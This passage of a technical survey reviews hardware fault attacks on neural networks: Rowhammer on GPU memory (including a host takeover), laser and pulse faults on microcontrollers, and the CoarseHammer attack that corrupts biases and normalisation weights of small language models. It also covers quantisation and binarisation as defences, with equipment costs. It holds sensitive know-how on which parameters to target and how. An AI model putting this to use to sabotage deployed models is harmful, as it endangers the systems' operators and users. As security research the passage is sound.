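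Each detected error stops every program on the card until someone resets it. At about one error per hour, and with about 18 minutes to recover from each, Lin and colleagues estimate roughly 5.5 hours of downtime a day. A prediction service on the card would often be offline but would not give wrong answers. The one silent error was more serious because its position was suitable for changing a page table, and Lin and colleagues used it to take over the host computer with both ECC and the IOMMU on. With the IOMMU off, they could also use 26 of the 94 detected errors, because the card lets programs run for about 10 milliseconds before it stops them. Preparation took four days, and the attack took less than two minutes.

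ECC therefore still gives good protection against direct attacks on weights. To change a particular set of weights, an attacker would need several flips within the same 16 bytes for each weight, and the A6000 had only one silent error in four banks. But one such error is enough to gain access to the whole memory, including the weights and the code that uses them. *GPUThor* demonstrated crashes and takeovers, but not wrong predictions. An attacker could presumably combine the takeover with the cuBLAS change from *GPUBreach*, since both rely on the same kind of access to the card.

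Lin and colleagues saw no bit flips on cards with HBM or GDDR6X memory, or on newer cards with GDDR6. Server cards such as the A100 and H100 use HBM, so the published attacks on working graphics cards concern desktop and workstation models. HBM may still be vulnerable, since *GPUHammer* cites laboratory tests in which an older version, HBM2, flipped after about 20,000 activations.

### Devices without DRAM

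Rowhammer does not apply to the microcontrollers in the laser, pulse and glitch experiments, because they have no DRAM. Their flash stores data as trapped charge, and each cell of their SRAM is a loop of transistors that holds its value while the power is on. Neither has leaking capacitors that need refreshing. A microcontroller also usually runs one fixed program, so an attacker has no way to run other code alongside it.

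Larger embedded devices, such as phones, have DRAM and run programs from many sources. Lin and colleagues cite an earlier attack, Drammer, that used Rowhammer to gain control of phones. A network whose weights are in a phone's memory could be exposed in the same way as one on a desktop computer.

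## What low-bitwidth weights change

In *GPUHammer*, a single flipped bit could ruin an FP16 network, while the original Bit-Flip Attack needed 13 chosen flips to ruin an 8-bit ResNet-18. Such differences lead many researchers to regard quantisation as a protection against faults. Quantisation limits the harm from random errors, but a quantised network usually still contains a few 32-bit numbers that an attacker can target.

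### The largest error one flip can cause

A two's complement integer with b bits has 2^b levels, and its top bit is worth half of them. Flipping bit k, counted from 0, moves a weight with scale S by

|Δw| = S × 2^k, where k is at most b − 1

A single bit flip can move a weight by at most 128 of the 256 levels in INT8 and 8 of the 16 levels in INT4, which is half the range in both formats.

In both INT8 and INT4, the most that one bit flip can change a weight is about the size of the largest weight in its layer. In the common symmetric scheme, the largest absolute weight M sets the scale S, so S = M/127 in INT8 and M/7 in INT4. The largest possible change is then 1.01M in INT8 and 1.14M in INT4. Floating-point formats have no comparable limit, since a flip in the highest exponent bit can make a weight enormous even if the other weights in the layer are small.

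INT4 weights have fewer harmless bits than INT8 weights. Flipping a random bit changes an INT8 weight by 12% of its range on average, and an INT4 weight by 23%. But an INT4 network has half as many bits, so if every bit is equally likely to fail, it has half as many flips, and the two effects almost cancel out.

A low-bitwidth format limits the size of the error in a weight, but a few errors are still enough to damage the network if the attacker chooses the weights well. *ZeBRA* (2021) points out that *Bit-Flip Attack* mostly selects top bits. Flipping these changes weights near 0 to about ±128 steps, the largest error the format allows.

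Using fewer bits per weight doesn't help much against such an attacker. Ghavami and colleagues tested B3FA, their attack on partly recovered networks, on MobileNetV2 with 8-bit, 6-bit and 4-bit weights. The attack flips the most significant bits, so the weights change by almost the same amount at each width. Accuracy on CIFAR-100 fell below 10% in all three versions when the attacker had recovered at least 80% of the network.

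### Four formats under the same pulse

Breier and colleagues compared the formats using real faults. They stored the weights of four ImageNet networks in FP32, FP16, INT8 and INT4 and exposed each version to the same kind of electromagnetic pulse. Before the attack, the choice of format made little difference to accuracy on their 4,096 test images:

| Network | FP32 | FP16 | INT8 | INT4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
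| ResNet-18 | 68.75% | 68.77% | 68.77% | 67.24% |
| ResNet-34 | 72.78% | 72.80% | 72.58% | 71.97% |
| ResNet-50 | 75.56% | 75.51% | 75.24% | 74.68% |
| VGG-11 | 68.31% | 68.34% | 68.19% | 68.16% |

In their description of the set-up, Breier and colleagues name the target as a separate 4-megabyte SRAM chip on a test board. A summary table in the same paper lists it as non-volatile memory, and Hommes and colleagues list it as a microcontroller, but the named chip is neither. The experiment shows what happens to a network once its weights are wrong, but not how easily a pulse could corrupt them in a finished product. Breier and colleagues leave tests on a working microcontroller to future work.

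Most of the networks were too large for the chip, so the researchers split the weights into 4-megabyte chunks. They damaged one chunk at a time and put it back into an otherwise intact network. This produced 352 damaged models, or one per chunk, so the results include no repeated trials. However, the pattern of errors was very repeatable over several days and after restarts.

Each pulse corrupted many bits, affecting about 15% of the bytes at the most sensitive spot on the chip. The share of wrong bits was similar in all four formats, so differences in accuracy come from how each format responds to errors.

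The next table gives accuracy after a pulse damaged the first, middle or last part of the network. Breier and colleagues left out the other combinations because their accuracy was very low wherever the damage occurred.

| Network | Format | Chunks | First | Middle | Last |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 | INT8 | 3 | 0.07% | 0.68% | 6.37% |
| ResNet-34 | INT8 | 6 | 0.10% | 0.12% | 53.05% |
| ResNet-50 | INT8 | 7 | 0.15% | 5.20% | 49.10% |
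| ResNet-50 | INT4 | 4 | 0.12% | 0.17% | 22.19% |
| VGG-11 | FP32 | 127 | 0.05% | 0.05% | 0.12% |
| VGG-11 | FP16 | 64 | 0.05% | 0.05% | 62.84% |
| VGG-11 | INT8 | 32 | 0.15% | 68.14% | 54.13% |
| VGG-11 | INT4 | 16 | 0.07% | 65.03% | 20.21% |

The floating-point networks nearly always fell to about chance accuracy (0.1%). In one FP32 chunk of ResNet-18, the weights ranged from −1.04 to 0.76 before the pulse and reached about 10^38 in both directions afterwards. On average, 1.27% of the weights in a damaged FP32 chunk became NaN. A sum that includes a NaN is also NaN, so one such weight can spoil most of the results in later layers. In FP16, only 0.10% of the weights became NaN, but this was usually enough to reduce accuracy to about chance. The one exception in the table is the last chunk of the FP16 VGG-11, which contained only 1.4 megabytes.

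The INT8 version of VGG-11 kept the accuracy of around 70% reported in the abstract only when the damage was in the middle chunks. Damage to the first chunk reduced accuracy to 0.15%. Breier and colleagues attribute the difference to the network's first fully connected layer, which has about 100 million weights. One chunk covers about 4% of this layer, and the pulse changed about 15% of the chunk, so only 0.6% of the layer's weights were wrong. The first chunk contains all the weights of the early convolutional layers, on which every later layer depends.

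To withstand the pulse, a network seems to need both bounded weights and a large surplus of them. The FP32 version has the same large layer but collapsed wherever the pulse struck, and ResNet-18, even in INT8, became useless after damage to any of its three chunks. Small devices rarely have room for surplus weights. Guillemé and colleagues (2025), as summarised by Breier and colleagues, simulated bit flips in an 8-bit network and found that it became more sensitive to them as they pruned more of its weights.

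INT4 did worse than INT8 in every position where the table allows a comparison, and the INT4 versions of ResNet-18 and ResNet-34 did too badly to be included. But the test was harder for INT4, because a 4-megabyte chunk holds about eight million INT4 weights, compared with four million in INT8 and one million in FP32. The FP32 networks collapsed even though each pulse reached a much smaller share of their weights.

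The type of error also favoured the integer formats. Many damaged bytes became 11111111 or 11111110. In INT8, these patterns mean −1 and −2 steps, so the weight ends up close to zero, much as if it had been pruned. In INT4, each such byte contains two weights of −1 or −2 steps, and the largest possible weight is only 7 steps. In FP32, four bytes of 11111110 form −1.7 × 10^38. The pulses therefore often caused a mild error in INT8 and an extreme one in FP32. Breier and colleagues attribute INT8's resilience to the limited range of integers. This is probably part of the explanation, but a fault that mainly flipped top bits would be a harder test of it.

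### Weights with a single bit

Binarisation is the extreme case of quantisation. Each weight has one bit, which stands for +α or −α, so a flip reverses the sign and changes the weight by 2α, its entire range. The harm is limited because α is usually close to the average magnitude of the original weights, not the largest. Every weight also has the same magnitude, so the attacker can't turn a small weight into a large one.

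Libano and colleagues (2020) exposed an FPGA to radiation to test how random faults affect networks with binary weights. According to Breier and colleagues' summary, the binary version of a small MNIST network produced 39% fewer wrong outputs than the FP32 version, but the share of those errors that changed the predicted digit was 12% higher. If both figures are relative, faults still caused about a third fewer misclassifications in the binary network (0.61 × 1.12 = 0.68). Breier and colleagues suggest that the binary network did better because it had fewer bits for radiation to hit.

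Binarisation also makes deliberate attacks harder. *RA-BNN* (2021) describes it as the most effective defence yet tried against the Bit-Flip Attack, ahead of methods such as making the network larger. Binarising a ResNet-20 raises the average number of flips needed to ruin it from 28 to 541, according to figures cited in *Bit-Flip Attacks on Quantized Neural Networks without Knowledge of Model Parameters* (Abumandour, Ramichetty and colleagues, 2026).

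Binarisation helps less when the attacker wants a particular wrong answer. In *T-BFA* (2020), an attack that made the network mistake one class for another needed only about five times as many flips on a binarised network and still succeeded more than 97% of the time. Ruining a network requires spoiling its answers for every class, which probably explains why binarisation increases the number of flips needed for that attack so much more.

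Binarised networks are also harder to attack with Rowhammer because they occupy far fewer memory pages. The backdoor attack in *Don't Knock! Rowhammer at the Backdoor of DNN Models* (2021) can flip at most one bit per page. Binarisation shrinks a ResNet-20 from about 66 pages to nine, so an attacker with this limit could not make 541 flips. But the same paper warns that binarised networks may still be vulnerable to fault attacks without this limit. A laser attack, for example, does not depend on how the operating system divides memory into pages.

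### The numbers that keep 32 bits

All these defences concern the weights. In a typical INT8 network, the biases remain 32-bit integers, partly because rounding a bias would shift all of a neuron's outputs in the same direction. Language models also usually keep the weights of their normalisation layers, which rescale activations, in a high-precision format. The published files of Llama 3.2 and Gemma 2, for instance, store these weights in FP32. Keeping biases and normalisation weights at high precision adds little to a model's size.

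A bit flip can change a bias far more than an INT8 weight. If a layer's weights and inputs both have a scale of 0.01, its biases have a scale of 0.0001, and flipping bit 30 of a bias changes it by about 107,000 (2^30 × 0.0001). A bit flip in one of the layer's INT8 weights changes that weight by at most 1.28.

The conversion to an 8-bit activation clips this error but doesn't restore the lost information. If the layer's outputs range from 0 to 5, an error of more than 5 always forces the output to one end of that range. At a scale of 0.0001, flipping any bit from bit 16 upwards, which is half of the 32 bits, causes an error this large. A convolutional layer adds the same bias at every position in the image, so one filter's entire output is stuck at the same value, whatever the image shows.

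Abumandour, Ramichetty and colleagues compared bit flips in INT8 weights with flips in high-precision numbers in six quantised networks, five for images and one for spoken commands. They flipped one random bit at a time and recorded the squared change in the network's raw scores. Depending on the network, the squared change was 65 to 12,000 times as large for a flip in a typical group of biases as for a flip in a typical group of INT8 weights, so the scores themselves moved roughly 8 to 110 times as far. In ResNet-18, a flip in a high-precision number lowered accuracy by a median of 75 percentage points, while the median drop for a flip in an INT8 weight was zero.

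### CoarseHammer in simulation and on a real machine

Abumandour and colleagues used this finding to build CoarseHammer, an attack that flips any bits it can among the high-precision numbers. The attacker must know the network's architecture to locate these numbers, but needs no weights, gradients or sample data. The researchers tested it on the same six networks and on four language models with 1.5 to 3.8 billion parameters.

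In the first experiments, which assumed ideal placement, software flipped every bit the attacker selected. The six smaller networks fell to chance accuracy within 32 flips in at least 89.8% of runs. The language models, which answered multiple-choice questions, fell to chance within 64 flips in at least 81.5% of runs. In successful runs, the median number of flips was at most 14 for the smaller networks and at most 24 for the language models.

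Flips spread at random over all the parameters did much less damage. After 64 flips, the median accuracy of five of the six smaller networks had hardly changed. INT8 weights make up between 90.3% and 99.8% of the parameter bits in these networks, so random flips seldom hit a high-precision number. At 99.8%, only about one run in eight would hit one at all. The sixth network, the speech model DS-CNN, stores 9.7% of its bits in 32-bit numbers, so about six of the 64 flips would land there. Its accuracy fell to chance in a third of the runs.

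Reducing the weights below 8 bits did not prevent the attack, because the biases and normalisation weights were not reduced. With 4-bit or 6-bit weights, the attack succeeded in 94.6% to 98.7% of runs on two ResNets and in 96% of runs on Llama.

The researchers then simulated memory chips in which only some cells, called weak cells, can flip. In their most resistant chip, one bit in 100 million could flip, compared with one in 57,000 on the module that Yao and colleagues attacked. They assumed that the attacker had searched one gigabyte of memory, or about 262,000 pages, for weak cells. The chance that any of these pages has a weak cell at a given position is about 0.26%, but the chance of finding one that matches any of the high-precision bits was at least 94.8%.

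On this chip, CoarseHammer reduced the smaller networks to chance accuracy in up to 84% of runs, depending on the network, while the Bit-Flip Attack, *DeepHammer* and B3FA never did. *DeepHammer* flipped more bits than CoarseHammer because its search takes the weak cells into account, but those bits were in INT8 weights and flipping them did too little damage. When the researchers instead counted a 10% relative loss of accuracy as success, *DeepHammer* did better than CoarseHammer in four of the 24 combinations of network and memory.

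Finally, they used Rowhammer on an Intel desktop computer that ran current software and had memory with a built-in defence against the attack. The table shows the results with 16 prepared pages of memory. The paper gives no real-machine result for the sixth smaller network, DenseNet121.

| Network | Accuracy before | Chance | Median accuracy after | Average flips |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-8 | 78.0% | 11.2% | 10.5% | 2.7 |
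| ResNet-18 | 95.9% | 11.2% | 9.3% | 11.7 |
| ResNet-50 | 96.1% | 11.2% | 21.6% | 9.7 |
| MobileNetV1 | 85.4% | 50% | 52.8% | 3.9 |
| DS-CNN | 92.0% | 9.6% | 9.9% | 2.8 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 62.2% | 25% | 25.0% | 66.3 |
| Gemma-2-2B | 56.5% | 25% | 25.0% | 64.2 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 60.4% | 25% | 25.0% | 66.9 |
| Phi-4-Mini | 63.3% | 25% | 25.0% | 67.0 |

This is an end-to-end demonstration, and unlike the attacker in *DeepHammer*, the attacker did not need to read the model file. Fewer than 3% of the attacks on the smaller networks crashed the program. The attacks flipped many more bits in the language models than had been needed under ideal placement, because the models' normalisation weights fill whole pages and so lie on more weak cells.

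However, the results on real machines may not show how vulnerable 32-bit integer biases are. Abumandour and colleagues note that PyTorch, the software they attacked, keeps the biases of quantised layers in floating point. Some of the damage may therefore have come from changes to exponent bits, as in the older attacks on full-precision networks.

It is unclear whether the attack would work on a microcontroller. Rowhammer needs DRAM, and the library that Gaine and colleagues used on their chip stores even the biases in 8 bits. On a chip with 32-bit biases in flash, a laser could set the high bits of positive biases to 1, but the high bits of most negative biases are already 1. Abumandour and colleagues mention lasers as another possible way to alter high-precision numbers but did not test this.

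### Protecting the small part that matters

*Resilient Neural Networks at the Edge*, an earlier master's thesis by Abumandour (2024), reports the same weakness. The two studies share an author, so they are not independent confirmation. The thesis describes how Rowhammer could carry out the attack, but all its flips were simulated. A median of 7 random flips among the high-precision numbers reduced a ResNet-8 to guessing. For a DenseNet121, the figure is 14 in the abstract and results table but 10 elsewhere in the text. Twenty flips made the language model GPT-2 produce meaningless text in 32 of 50 trials.

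A ResNet-50 in the thesis never fell to chance accuracy within a practical number of bit flips, whereas the one in the 2026 paper did so after a median of 14 ideally placed flips. The two networks were trained separately and differed in accuracy before the attack, so the number of flips needed for one trained model may not predict well the number needed for another.

The experiments suggest that quantisation protects a network fairly well against random bit flips, because most of them hit small integers and the possible error is bounded. It offers little protection when an attacker can choose the target. An attacker who knows the weights can select a few damaging top bits, and one who knows only the architecture can aim for the biases or normalisation weights.

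Many existing defences do not block this second route. Some protect only the INT8 weights, on the assumption that the other numbers are too few for Rowhammer to hit. Limiting the range of activations did not lower CoarseHammer's success rate in any of the six smaller networks, since 8-bit inference already clips activations to nearly the same range. Fine-tuning the model during the attack had often defeated the planned bit flips of Dong and colleagues. Against CoarseHammer, it stopped only some of the attacks on ResNet-18 and ResNet-50 from reducing accuracy to chance, and none of those on the other four networks.

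The high-precision numbers are so few that a device can store several copies of them with little extra memory. Abumandour kept three copies and had the program take a majority vote before each use. This required at most 8.2% more storage and slowed inference by 0.3% on average. Without the copies, 32 flips reduced accuracy by at least a tenth in 52.8% to 100% of runs, depending on the network. The copies cut this to at most 0.7% of runs, even though the flips could land in any of the three. The vote does not cover the 8-bit weights, so an attacker who knows their values could still use the Bit-Flip Attack.

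## Why many papers leave out the limits of embedded devices

Researchers often justify work on fault attacks by pointing to small devices that an attacker can pick up and open, but much of that work tests conditions that such devices do not have. Rakin and colleagues made this complaint about number formats in 2019. Dumont and colleagues extended it to simulation in 2021, and to the choice of networks and the type of memory in 2023. The complaint about number formats is now mostly out of date, but the others still apply to much of the field.

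### What the critics say is missing

Rakin and colleagues objected that two earlier attacks, *DeepLaser* and the one that Liu and colleagues simulated in 2017, used floating-point networks, while many applications already ran on 8-bit hardware such as Google's Tensor Processing Unit. The objection applies more to the 2017 attack than to *DeepLaser*. In one passage, Rakin and colleagues describe both as attempts to attack weights in DRAM with Rowhammer, but the *DeepLaser* team used a laser to skip instructions on a microcontroller. Skipping an instruction can set a neuron's output to 0 whether the weights are floating-point numbers or integers.

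In 2021, Dumont and colleagues concluded that most studies either stopped at simulation or did "not take into consideration the characteristics of embedded models", such as low-bitwidth weights. In 2023, Dumont and colleagues wrote that earlier attacks on weights relied on simulation or on Rowhammer, which needs DRAM and so does not work on a microcontroller. They added that the simulations used large image networks, while many microcontrollers run small, fully connected ones. Both times, the researchers used the criticism to introduce their own experiments, which is a reason to check it.

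The table compares common assumptions with what researchers found in the physical experiments on microcontrollers. The last column is an interpretation.

| Common assumption | On a microcontroller | Likely effect of ignoring the difference |
|---|---|---|
| Floating-point weights | usually 8-bit integers | overstates the harm from a random flip |
| Millions of weights | 620 in one experiment, 70,914 in another | could go either way |
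| Weights in DRAM | weights in flash | makes Rowhammer look possible |
| Any bit can flip in either direction | a laser aimed at flash can only set bits to 1 | overstates the attacker's choice |
| Perfect timing | prediction time can vary | understates the effort |
| Faults cause wrong answers | some faults crash the chip | makes attacks look harder to notice |

A larger network could be easier to attack because it gives the attacker more bits to choose from, or harder because it has more intact weights to outweigh an error. Breier and colleagues point out that compressing a model for a small device often removes this redundancy. Tests on large networks may therefore overstate the safety of small ones.

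Timing gets little attention in the literature, according to Dumont and colleagues. A network's prediction time varies, so it is hard to hit the last layers. If a prediction takes 100 milliseconds, give or take 1%, an instruction near the end may run up to a millisecond early or late, which is 8,000 clock cycles on an 8-megahertz processor. Many laboratory experiments avoid this problem by having the program signal when to inject the fault. Fukuda and colleagues, and later Lee and colleagues, timed their glitches from the chip's power consumption instead, so varying prediction times do not rule out an attack.

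Faults in code can cause crashes more often than wrong answers. In *ObfusBFA*, Yan, Qiu and Zhang (2025) reversed each of the 154,554 conditional jumps in OpenBLAS, a widely used mathematics library, and measured the effect on a ResNet-50. Of these changes, 85 lowered accuracy and 148 caused a crash or a timeout. Their method for finding critical bits ignores bits that only cause a crash. This makes sense for studying wrong predictions, but a fault that restarts a camera may alert its owner to the attack.

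Some features of embedded devices help the attacker. Breier and colleagues note that TensorFlow Lite, Google's software for running networks on small devices, plans its memory use in advance, which they consider a predictable target for electromagnetic pulses. A study that leaves out embedded devices can therefore miss weaknesses as well as obstacles to an attack.

### Testing the complaint

The 2021 review by Dumont and colleagues lists four attacks in a table, none of which combined real faults with low-bitwidth weights. Three were simulations, and the fourth, *DeepLaser*, used 32-bit floating-point numbers. But the review does not mention *DeepHammer*, which had flipped chosen bits of 8-bit weights in a desktop computer's memory the year before. The review's complaint was therefore accurate for microcontrollers in 2021, but too broad for quantised networks in general.

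For a more recent sample, Breier and colleagues list eight studies of faults and number formats, including their own, and give the format and platform of each. The grouping and counts below are based on their entries but are new to this report.

| Number format | Simulated faults | Real faults |
|---|---|---|
| Floating point only | Hong and colleagues; *SNIFF* | none |
| Integers only | Rakin and colleagues; Guillemé and colleagues | Gaine and colleagues; Goswami and colleagues |
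| Floating point and low-bitwidth | none | Libano and colleagues; Breier and colleagues |

Half of the studies used only simulated faults, so the complaint about simulation is still partly valid. The complaint about number formats is much weaker, because six of the eight entries include integer or one-bit weights. The two entries that give only floating-point formats date from 2019 and 2020.

An experiment can use real faults without showing a realistic attack on an embedded device. Libano and colleagues used radiation to study accidental faults, and Breier and colleagues disturbed a separate memory chip and ran the damaged networks elsewhere. Only the studies by Gaine and by Goswami combine integer weights with deliberate, real faults on a platform that runs a network for small devices. The sample is also biased, because Breier and colleagues chose it for a paper on number formats and had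 reason to include work on quantisation.

A table in *DeepNcode* (2024) provides a second sample, chosen for a paper on defences. Its 11 entries give the type of fault and the networks attacked, but not the number format or whether the faults were real or simulated. By a count made for this report, seven entries involve large image networks such as VGG and ResNet, and all seven use bit flips. Of the four that involve smaller networks, two use instruction skips, one uses bit flips and one uses timing errors. This supports the complaint about large networks and shows that the choice of fault is related to the choice of network.

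But Dumont and colleagues were wrong to write that simulation studies had "exclusively" used complex vision networks. Eight of the 19 networks that Hong and colleagues tested were for MNIST digits, and the smallest had 21,840 parameters. Even in FP32, those parameters take up about 87 kilobytes, which would fit in the 128 kilobytes of flash on the microcontroller that Dumont and colleagues attacked, if the program needed little space. Kevin Hector, a co-author of the 2023 paper, had simulated attacks on a fully connected MNIST network the year before.

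The complaint about number formats mostly doesn't apply to work since the Bit-Flip Attack. Rakin and colleagues used 4-, 6- and 8-bit weights from the start, and most later versions of the attack also target quantised networks. In 2024, *DeepNcode* described most attacks on networks as flipping bits in the memory that holds quantised parameters. Some newer attacks, such as *GPUHammer* and OneFlip, target floating-point networks instead.

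Rakin and colleagues argued that attacks on weights had become more serious because compressed networks now run on phones and small connected devices, which often lack checks on stored data. Yet they assumed that the weights were in DRAM and that the attacker could use Rowhammer to flip any chosen bit, assumptions that fit a phone much better than a microcontroller.

### Possible reasons

The critics point out that many papers leave out the limits of embedded devices, but they do not ask other researchers why. Written sources support some possible reasons, but any estimate of how much each one influenced researchers is an inference.

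One reason may be the default settings of research software. Breier and colleagues state that FP32 is the standard format for training networks on CPUs and GPUs. Early attackers may have kept the format in which they had trained or downloaded a model, though this is an inference. It is plausible for the first papers but explains little after 2019. Rakin and colleagues converted four ImageNet networks to 8 bits without retraining, and each lost less than half a percentage point of accuracy.

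Another likely reason is that papers use standard benchmark networks, which can be too large for embedded devices. The weights of an 8-bit ResNet-18 take up 11.7 megabytes, about 90 times the flash of the microcontroller that Dumont and colleagues attacked. AlexNet's weights take up 61 megabytes, more than 460 times the flash. Even ResNet-20, the smallest network in many of these studies, has about 270,000 weights and would need twice the available flash.

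Researchers probably keep using these networks because others have used them. They want to show that a new attack needs fewer flips than the Bit-Flip Attack, or that a defence forces the attacker to make more, and both comparisons are easiest on a network that earlier papers used. This motive is an inference, but the defence papers fit it. *DeepNcode* reports results for ResNet-18, ResNet-20 and VGG-11, and *Aegis* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) reports results for ResNet-32 and VGG-16.

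Testing a defence on large networks can hide its overhead on a small device. According to *DeepNcode*, which presents a competing method, *Aegis* has acceptable overhead on large models but requires more than three times the space on small ones. *DeepNcode* itself adds between 50% and 125% to the memory needed for the weights. The 71-kilobyte classifier that Gaine and colleagues attacked would then need between 106 and 160 kilobytes. A chip with 128 kilobytes of flash could not hold the larger version, and the smaller one would leave little room for the program.

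A third possible reason is that floating-point weights make it easy to get a dramatic result, such as destroying a network with millions of weights by flipping one bit. There is no direct evidence that this influenced anyone's choice of format. Hong and colleagues, who reported the best-known collapses of this kind, also tested an 8-bit network and reported that no single flip did serious harm. Since 2019, researchers have also been able to get striking results without floating point, such as an attack that needs only 13 flips among 93 million bits.

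### The cost and skill of laboratory work

The best-documented reason for relying on simulation is that physical experiments are difficult. In *How Practical Are Fault Injection Attacks Really*, Breier and Hou compare methods by equipment cost, the access they require, whether the chip must be opened, and how precise the faults are. The table gives the prices they cite in US dollars.

| Method | Typical equipment | Cheapest example | Main requirement |
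|---|---|---|---|
| Voltage glitch | wires and a power source | about $30 | access to the supply line |
| Clock glitch | a simple programmable board | under $130 | control of an external clock |
| Electromagnetic pulse | about $30,000 | a few hundred dollars | possession of the device |
| Laser | about $100,000 | under $500 | an opened chip |
| Rowhammer | an ordinary computer | no special equipment | ability to run code on a machine with DRAM |

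The laser price is uncertain, since Breier and Hou also write that a complete set-up normally costs less than $50,000. Either price would deter a machine-learning group that needs only a graphics card for its other work. But equipment cost alone does not explain the lack of physical experiments, because some equipment is much cheaper. Researchers used the $30 board to attack the protected areas of Intel and AMD processors, but they also needed detailed knowledge of the chips.

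Skill and time are harder to obtain than equipment. For a laser attack, the experimenter has to remove the package without breaking the chip or its fine connecting wires, and sometimes thin the silicon. In the 2021 experiment by Dumont and colleagues, leftover plastic from the package blocked the laser over part of the flash memory. The experimenter also has to learn how the memory is organised and find settings that cause useful faults. These skills are common in laboratories that test smartcards but much less common in groups that study neural networks.

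Breier and Hou conclude that fault attacks are practical in many situations, especially for an attacker with physical access. This conclusion is well supported for faults in general. Their main table lists the cheapest known way to cause each type of fault on each type of device, but not the cost of a complete attack on a neural network, which may require faults in several chosen weights. They also selected studies that described their equipment well, so their survey does not show how often attempts fail.

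Their conclusion is difficult to apply to neural networks, mainly because of the precision required. Breier and Hou define a bit flip as a change to a bit the attacker has selected, and report that most fault attacks on neural networks use this model. Cheap methods often do not let the attacker select the bit. Plundervolt, an attack that uses software to lower an Intel processor's voltage, flipped bits that the attacker could not choose. Evidence that faults can be caused cheaply is therefore only weak evidence that an attacker can cheaply produce the precise flips assumed in a simulation.

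### Assumptions that pass from paper to paper

Researchers who test a defence have to decide what the attacker can do, and those behind three defences from 2023 to 2025 made very similar assumptions. *Aegis* adds extra classifiers to a network's hidden layers and randomly varies which of them can give the answer, so the attacker does not know which layer to damage. *DeepNcode* stores each weight as a longer code word, so that changing one valid weight into another takes several bit flips. *ObfusBFA* inserts random dummy operations that move the vulnerable bits to unpredictable addresses.

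| Defence | What the attacker can change | What the attacker knows |
|---|---|---|
| *Aegis* | chosen bits of the parameters | the model and the defence, but not its random numbers |
| *DeepNcode* | any chosen bit in data memory | the model and where DRAM stores it |
| *ObfusBFA* | the victim's data and code in DRAM | the original model, its training data and the defence, but not its random numbers |

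All three papers cite earlier work for these assumptions. Wang and colleagues introduce theirs with "Following the previous works", and Yan and colleagues adopt the "conventional threat model". *DeepNcode* refers to a white-box model "widely utilized in previous works" and focuses on Rowhammer because most earlier studies did. The papers do not explain why they reuse these assumptions, but shared assumptions make results easier to compare and save researchers from justifying each one again.

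Borrowed assumptions can conflict with the device a paper is supposed to protect. The introduction to *DeepNcode* describes embedded networks within an attacker's physical reach, but the paper assumes an attacker who runs a program on the victim's machine and flips bits in DRAM. The defence stores weights as code words and relies on a routine to decode them. The paper assumes this routine is safe because program memory is typically flash, which it describes as resistant to Rowhammer "and most of the other fault injection methods".

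That assumption is hard to reconcile with the experiments on microcontrollers. Lasers have changed instructions as the processor read them from flash, and electromagnetic pulses and glitches have made processors skip instructions. An attacker with such equipment could target the decoder. On an ordinary computer, a running program's code is in DRAM, so Rowhammer may alter it too, as Chen and colleagues showed with compiled networks. The assumption is most plausible for a device that runs its program directly from flash but keeps its weights in DRAM.

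A result from one machine can also become a general standard. Wang and colleagues measure the difficulty of an attack by the number of bits the attacker must flip, and cite *DeepHammer*'s maximum of 24 flips as an example of what is practical. That figure comes from an attack on a desktop computer with DDR3 memory. It has little bearing on attacks with a laser, which can set the same bit position in many weights as the processor reads them one after another, or with a pulse that corrupts thousands of bytes at once.

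Wang and colleagues also cite one source inconsistently as evidence that such attacks are practical. They cite it in the introduction for an attack on shared FPGAs, but later for a Rowhammer attack on a PC. The error does not undermine their argument, because *DeepHammer* had demonstrated such an attack and they also tested the threat on a PC. But it shows how easily papers can lose hardware details when they cite one another for an assumption.

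Some defences depend on the type of fault. Yan and colleagues try to turn carefully chosen bit flips into random ones, which rarely harm a network. This is a sensible defence against an attacker who can make only a few precise changes, but it would probably help much less against the pulses that Breier and colleagues used, which did great damage without targeting specific bits.

### The case for simpler assumptions

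A paper can reasonably leave out the limits of microcontrollers when its target is another kind of machine. *GPUHammer* attacked FP16 networks on a workstation graphics card, and such networks are common on servers. Some embedded devices also resemble servers more than microcontrollers. Wang and colleagues mention NVIDIA's Jetson boards, small computers for robots and vehicles, as examples of embedded hardware without error-correcting memory. Rowhammer is a reasonable concern for devices with DRAM, although each board would need its own test. The omission becomes a problem only when researchers apply results from such machines to a sensor with a small microcontroller.

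It also makes sense to test a defence against a powerful attacker, because a product judged safe against a weak one may become vulnerable when a better tool appears. Wang and colleagues gave the attacker full knowledge of the model and precise control over its bits, and found an unexpected weakness in binarisation, which had been one of the strongest defences against attacks that ruin overall accuracy. TBT, an attack that plants a backdoor, needed 206 bit flips in an ordinary network but only 50 in the binarised version to achieve a similar success rate.

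This caution causes false alarms, as Adhikary, Petrucci and colleagues explain in *The Apprentice Guide to Automated Fault Injection Simulation for Security Evaluation*, a survey of simulation tools. For example, suppose a weight is stored as 11100110, which is −26 in INT8. Flipping the top bit changes it to 102, which may ruin the network in a simulation. On a microcontroller where a laser can only set bits to 1, the laser can't make that change because the top bit is already 1. Designers usually prefer a false alarm to a missed attack, but unnecessary protection takes up memory that a small chip may not have.

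A worst-case assumption about bit flips does not cover every kind of attack. Assuming that an attacker can change any weight but cannot disturb the program overstates a real attacker's control over the weights and leaves out attacks on the program. According to Adhikary and colleagues, the usual model of a single flipped bit misses the timing errors and changes to several neighbouring bits that voltage glitches, electromagnetic pulses and lasers can cause. A simple instruction skip also does not represent a corrupted program counter. They also found that most studies either do not check whether their assumed faults are feasible or assume a very powerful attacker as a precaution.

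Developers can simulate faults before a chip exists, when weaknesses are still cheap to correct, and without risking damage to hardware. Simulation also shows exactly which change caused a wrong answer. This is often unclear in a physical experiment, as Kučerák and colleagues found with the Intel stick.

Simulation can also help an experimenter decide where to aim. In the laser attack by Dumont and colleagues, one column of the flash held about 150 weights, and there are more than 10^24 ways to choose 20 of them, too many to try with a laser. The researchers instead measured which faults the laser could cause, then used a simulation limited to those faults to choose the weights.

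Other researchers have automated this combination of measurement and simulation. Adhikary and colleagues describe CELTIC, a tool that injects faults into the actual chip, records which kinds occur often enough to matter, and simulates only those. The predictions depend on how well the measurements cover the chip's behaviour. When Gaine and colleagues attacked ReLU, for example, their simulation was accurate for the laser but underestimated the effects of electromagnetic pulses, which also caused an error that the simulation did not include.

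## How the concern spread to vendors and certifiers

Physical fault attacks on neural networks have become more common, even though the laboratory work is expensive and difficult. Hommes and colleagues list 18 studies of these attacks in a table, including their own LATCH attack. They don't give totals by year, so the counts below are this report's own tally of their entries.

| Year | Studies | Methods | Targets |
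|---|---|---|---|
| 2018 | 1 | laser | microcontroller |
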